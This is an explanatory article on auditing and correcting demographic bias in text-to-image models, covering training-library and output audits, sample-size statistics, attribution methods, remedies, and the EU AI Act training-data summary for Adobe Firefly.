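Once developers have decided what mix of doctors or engineers they want, they need to know what their model shows now and why. It helps to start with the training pictures. Developers who look only at the output can see that most of the engineers are men, but they can't tell whether the pictures, the captions or later training caused it. They may then add a debiasing layer to make up for a fault in the captions.

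### Auditing the library

The library may have some of the information, since contributors can record the gender, age or ethnicity of the people pictured, but many pictures come without it. Software can label the rest. In one published example, Girrbach and colleagues detected the people in LAION's pictures, then had three vision-language models label apparent gender in a sample of three million detections. They kept mainly the labels on which all three models agreed, and used 100,000 examples to train a faster classifier for the whole dataset. The classifier was right in 97.2 per cent of test cases.

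Ethnicity is harder to label, and the classifier marked more than half of the people as "unclear". On a test set of 648 pictures, it agreed with two human annotators (0.638 on Cohen's kappa) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.654), where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A better classifier would probably not help much, because people disagree about what they see. An audit should report the unclear cases separately and use people's own descriptions of their ethnicity where the library has them.

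The developer next measures how often the captions state an attribute for each group, because pictures with captions that leave the attribute out strongly influence the default. The captions to check are the text that the model will train on, which may be titles, lists of keywords or generated captions. A plain random sample may include too few people from the smaller group. If 10 per cent of a library's mechanics are women, a sample of 1,000 mechanics will include only about 100 women. If 68 of their captions mention gender, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59 to 77 per cent. Sampling 400 women and 400 men separately narrows the uncertainty to about five points either way.

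A developer can find missing scenes by counting how often each group appears in each setting. Suppose a library has 100,000 pictures of people, of which 1,000 show wheelchair users and 30,000 show offices. If the two were unrelated, about 300 pictures would show a wheelchair user in an office. If the developer finds only 15, the library rarely shows wheelchair users in offices, even though it has pictures of both.

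Girrbach and colleagues made a similar comparison between groups of people and topics in LAION. The topics most strongly associated with white people included ageing, management, pregnancy and flowers, while those for Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military. A developer can't use this method to find a scene that the library lacks for everyone, such as a dim, cluttered workshop. To find such a gap, the developer needs to compare the library with outside images, such as photographs engineers have taken at their own workplaces.

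### Auditing the output

The second audit uses prompts that don't specify the attribute. Small changes in wording can reverse the result, as they did for Stable Diffusion's attorneys, so Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several prompts per occupation.

The auditor should fix or record everything else that could affect the picture, such as the model version, guidance weight and sampling method. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines how the apparent gender of lawyers in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 changes with the sampling settings when the trained model stays the same. Two teams that audit the same model with different settings may therefore get different results.

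A regional rule like Firefly's can make the same model give different results in different countries, so all requests in a test should come from one country. The auditor can then repeat the whole test from another. Developers can also log the text that reaches the image model after any rewriting, which outsiders usually can't see.

Developers have a further advantage, because they can run the same prompts after every stage of development. Suppose men make up 85 per cent of the engineers in the images after the main training run, 70 per cent after preference training, 55 per cent once a language model rewrites the prompts, and 50 per cent once a debiasing layer is added. Anyone who tested only the finished product would think there was nothing to fix. But a customer who runs the downloaded model without the prompt rewriting or the debiasing layer would get 70 per cent men.

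The number of pictures determines how small a difference the audit can detect. If a share p̂ of n pictures show men, the 95 per cent interval for the model's true share is approximately

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

With 70 men in 100 pictures, the interval runs from about 61 to 79 per cent. That is enough to rule out an even split, but a true share of 65 per cent would still be plausible. Telling two models apart takes more pictures, because both shares are uncertain. To compare two models with true shares p₁ and p₂, and have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the auditor needs about

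n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pictures from each. For 70 and 60 per cent, this comes to about 350 per model, and the auditor needs that many for every prompt that is to have its own result.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more pictures. In the earlier invented example, a stock share of 6.5 per cent raised the proportion of men by 1.3 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 70 to 71.3 per cent would take about 19,000 pictures per model. Detecting a rise of five points, as in the example of a developer that licensed a whole library, would take about 1,250 pictures per model.

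Vice and colleagues audited 103 models using 300 pictures per model, three for each of 100 objects. That suits a broad comparison, but a developer can learn little about any single default from three pictures. A model that draws men 60 per cent of the time would produce three men in a row more than a fifth of the time.

### Finding the cause

If women make up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 per cent of those in the output, the two audits show a gap but not its cause. To find the cause, the developer has to change one thing and retrain the model.

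The most direct test would be to train small models from scratch on different versions of the data. One version includes the stock pictures. In another, the developer replaces them with other photographs of the same subjects, because removing them would also reduce the number of engineers in the data, which could change the result by itself. A third version keeps the stock pictures but has rewritten captions. Everything else stays the same, including the text encoder and the length of training.

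The developer should also train each version several times, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Generating 19,000 pictures from one pair of models would measure their difference very precisely, but wouldn't show that the stock material caused it.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models trained with and without stock material. The closest experiment on captions, by Brack and colleagues, used web pictures and a model that already had defaults, so it can't show what stock captions would do to a new model.

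Another result from Brack and colleagues suggests that such tests needn't be large. Training on 66,000 pictures, each used 15 times, worked about as well as training on a million pictures used once. The model followed prompts less well only when trained on fewer than about 5,000 pictures. However, they chose the smaller sets to keep the pictures varied, and in this test they measured visual appeal and prompt-following, not who appeared in the generated images.

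*Bias Begets Bias* (2024) describes an experiment that isolates the text encoder's contribution to bias. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on 36,000 generated pictures of nurses and philosophers, with men and women equally common in both jobs. They gave it prompts in a numerical form that already contained a gender bias. The model still produced more female nurses and more male philosophers. Its pictures were tiny, and some contained no person, but the experiment shows that balanced training pictures don't guarantee balanced output.

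Retraining a large model for every question is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, begin with the finished model and train it further to remove what it learned from one group of pictures, while keeping its behaviour on the rest close to the original. They then compare how well the two models explain a particular generated picture x with prompt c:

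influence of group k = L(x | c, full model) − L(x | c, model without group k)

L is a computable lower bound on the logarithm of the probability a model gives the picture. A positive score suggests that the group contributed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the method was about 100 times faster than retraining. Murata and colleagues also tested it on artistic styles in Stable Diffusion.

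A developer could treat stock pictures as one of the groups, but the score would measure only how much stock contributed to one picture. To measure its effect on a default, the developer would have to generate pictures of engineers with both models and count them. The method also assumes that the groups don't overlap. A stock photograph copied from a dentist's website would probably end up in the wrong group, and its influence would remain after the developer removed "stock". For large models, Murata and colleagues checked their estimates against models they had retrained from an existing one, and these would keep anything the existing model had already learned from stock.

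In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) write that current attribution methods are not reliable or robust enough for real use, and they propose another. For now, attribution is most useful for deciding which retraining experiment to run.

A test that takes fewer resources is to check the model's output for a library's characteristic look. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes software trained to recognise which dataset a picture came from. The software was nearly as accurate at classifying pictures from diffusion models trained on those datasets. A developer could train a similar classifier to tell stock photographs of engineers from other photographs of engineers, then apply it to the model's output. A high score would show that the output resembles stock photographs,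 but preference training could produce the same resemblance.

### Choosing a remedy

The possible remedies act at different points, so each leaves something unchanged.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Buying missing pictures | What the model has a chance to learn | The captions of older pictures, and later training |
| Reweighting | How often the model sees each picture | The variety within each group, and the text encoder |
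| Recaptioning | Which words go with each picture | Who and what the pictures show |
| Changing the reward data | Which pictures become more common | Scenes that the model can't draw |
| Adding a debiasing layer | The prompt or sampling for each request | The model itself |

Buying pictures is the only remedy that can supply a scene the training set lacks. Adobe has bought material to fill gaps but has published no measurements of the effect. The nearest evidence comes from *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024), which estimated how much each celebrity's pictures contributed to the demographic diversity of the output of a model trained on celebrity faces. The top contributors tended to come from outside the majority groups, and leaving out their pictures could reduce diversity. This suggests that a small number of well-chosen pictures can matter,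 though the study tested removing faces rather than buying scenes.

Captions for new pictures can also repeat the habits of old captions, so the purchase order should specify how contributors describe people as well as whom they photograph.

Reweighting costs less, because the developer uses the existing pictures and shows some of them to the model more often. To raise a group from a share p of the pictures to a target share t, the developer gives its pictures a weight of

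w = t(1 − p) / [p(1 − t)]

Raising women from 10 to 50 per cent of the mechanics requires giving each picture of a woman a weight of 9. But in the earlier collection of 1,000 mechanics, only 32 women and 630 men had unmarked captions, so balancing those would require a weight of about 20. Brack and colleagues' result with 15 repetitions suggests that a model can tolerate a good deal of repetition, but it would still be trained on the same few women in the same garages. In *Bias Begets Bias*, perfectly balanced pictures didn't remove the skew, so reweighting may also fail if the text encoder already associates mechanics with men.

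Recaptioning removes differences in marking only if the new captions treat every group alike. In the experiment by Brack and colleagues, generated captions brought the output closer to the mix in the training pictures, which meant more men. A developer who wants an even split between men and women therefore has to change the pictures or their weights as well. Long captions can also make the results of short prompts blander.

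Zeng and colleagues report that training with several captions for each picture worked better than training with one, especially when pictures were scarce. A developer could use this to reduce marking by giving every picture of an engineer some captions that state gender and some that don't, at the same rate for women and men. Captions that state gender would teach the model to follow a request for a female engineer, while those that don't would be paired with the same mix of people as the library. Nobody seems to have tested this. The captioning model should also work from the cropped picture that the image model trains on, as Zeng and colleagues' does. Otherwise a caption may mention a hard hat that the crop has removed.

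Changing the reward data can have a large effect without new training pictures, as it did in the experiment by Cai and colleagues. But the size of the effect is hard to predict from a reward model's scores, and tuning can reduce ethnic variety, so the developer has to repeat the output audit after tuning.

A debiasing layer is the quickest option to install and remove. *How Bias Binds* (2025) presents a method that works during generation and needs no retraining. The method deals with gender in prompts that combine an occupation with an object, and it improved the researchers' measure of debiasing by more than 10 per cent without reducing picture quality. Other layers have overcorrected badly, as EntiGen did with skin tone, or overridden explicit requests, as Firefly did. A layer also has no effect when people download the model and run it without the layer.

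Captions are usually the best place to start, because new or reweighted pictures have less effect on plain prompts if their captions are skewed. Buying pictures makes most sense where the audit finds hardly any examples, and new reward data is most useful where the skew appears only after preference training. A layer is best for things that depend on the user, such as the country in which a clinic operates. After each change, the developer should repeat the audit and add prompts that do state the attribute. These show whether a change that improved the mix for "engineer" has also stopped the model from producing "an old white man" when asked.

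### What the EU summary reveals

Outsiders can audit the output of a model, but for the rest they depend on what its developer publishes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Adobe's summary for Firefly Image Model 5, dated November 2025, contains these answers:

| Subject | Adobe's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | More than 1 billion images and 10,000 to 1 million hours of video |
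| Types of content | Photography, illustrations, vector and multi-layered images; stock footage |
| Commercially licensed data | Yes, images and video |
| Other private datasets | Yes, images and video; no names |
| Public datasets | OpenImages v7 and others with permissive licences |
| Synthetic data | Images from Firefly Image Model 5 and an internal Adobe model |
| Other relevant characteristics | "N/A" |

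The summary shows that Adobe used several kinds of material besides licensed pictures, including public-domain images from sites such as Flickr, but it is of little use for studying defaults. "More than 1 billion" is the highest range on the form, so a developer with 50 billion images would give the same answer. Adobe doesn't name Adobe Stock or give any source's share, so nobody can calculate the stock share λ. Adobe also gives no figure for the synthetic images, so the size of any feedback loop is unknown. It doesn't say who appears in the pictures or how it wrote the captions.

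Adobe's 2024 slides, presented by Li, compare the skin colour, gender and age of the people generated by two image models. They also describe an ethics committee that reviews the risk of misrepresentation before a launch. These checks concern the output, and the slides give no equivalent count for the training pictures.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists "national/regional or demographic specificities" as examples in its entry for other relevant characteristics of the training data. Developers have to provide them only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to describe. Adobe's "N/A" may therefore be acceptable, although it is hard to see why demographics would be irrelevant to a model that draws people.

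In other parts of the form, developers have to disclose less about licensed data than about scraped data. A developer that crawls websites has to describe the content, including its "geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics". One that licenses pictures from their owners only has to confirm that it does so and state whether the data are text, images, video or something else. A company that scraped a library's previews would have to disclose more about the people in them than one that licensed the whole library.

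The European Commission explains that licensed data need less disclosure because the copyright owners are parties to the contract. That makes sense for copyright, since the owners already know about the deal, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know why the model draws mostly male engineers. Yet the Commission also wants the summaries to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination.

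The form also leaves out most of the choices developers make after they acquire the pictures. They don't have to report AI-written image descriptions as synthetic data, so they can recaption all their pictures without mentioning it. The section on removing illegal content excludes ordinary data selection, which would include an aesthetic filter. The form does cover human ratings, because its examples of "other sources" include data that people label for the developer and human feedback for reinforcement learning. Adobe answered "No" to the question about other sources, so either it used no such data or it understood the question more narrowly.

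The Commission also asks for a general description of private datasets that aren't publicly known. Adobe confirms that it obtained private datasets from third parties but doesn't describe them. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to check whether developers have completed the form correctly and to demand changes. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

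A developer can complete a public summary of training content well and still reveal very little. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded five summaries they had found by January 2026. Bria's summary for its model 3.2 got a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness, with full marks for its section on private data. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that a model trained only on licensed data needs relatively little disclosure. They found no summaries from Google, OpenAI, Meta or three other large developers. Adobe's was not among the five, perhaps because there is no common place to publish summaries.

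### Better documentation and contracts

A developer that has audited its library could publish most of what outsiders need without releasing any pictures. For perhaps 50 common subjects, it could report each group's share, the share of unclear cases, the marking rates, and the proportion of each group's pictures that passed the aesthetic filter. It could also name the captioning model and publish the instructions given to it. A researcher could then predict the default for "engineer" and compare the prediction with the output. The Commission's form has room for voluntary comments, where a developer could link to such a document, but Adobe wrote "N/A" there too.

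Developers can publish only what the library supplies and allows them to share, and the licence contract can set both. It could require the library to deliver its keywords and to record whether the person in a picture stated their own ethnicity or a contributor guessed it. It could also require a label on every generated picture and let the developer publish totals. Publishing totals is safer than publishing labels for individual people, who may have agreed to state their ethnicity for customers' searches but not for a public dataset.

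A contract could also change what photographers produce. A flat fee per picture gives contributors no financial reason to photograph a disabled engineer at work if another smiling engineer in a hard hat earns the same. Methods for crediting contributors, like the one tested on celebrity faces, might eventually show which pictures add variety to a model's output. Until they are reliable, the developer could pay a fixed bonus for scenes its audit found missing.
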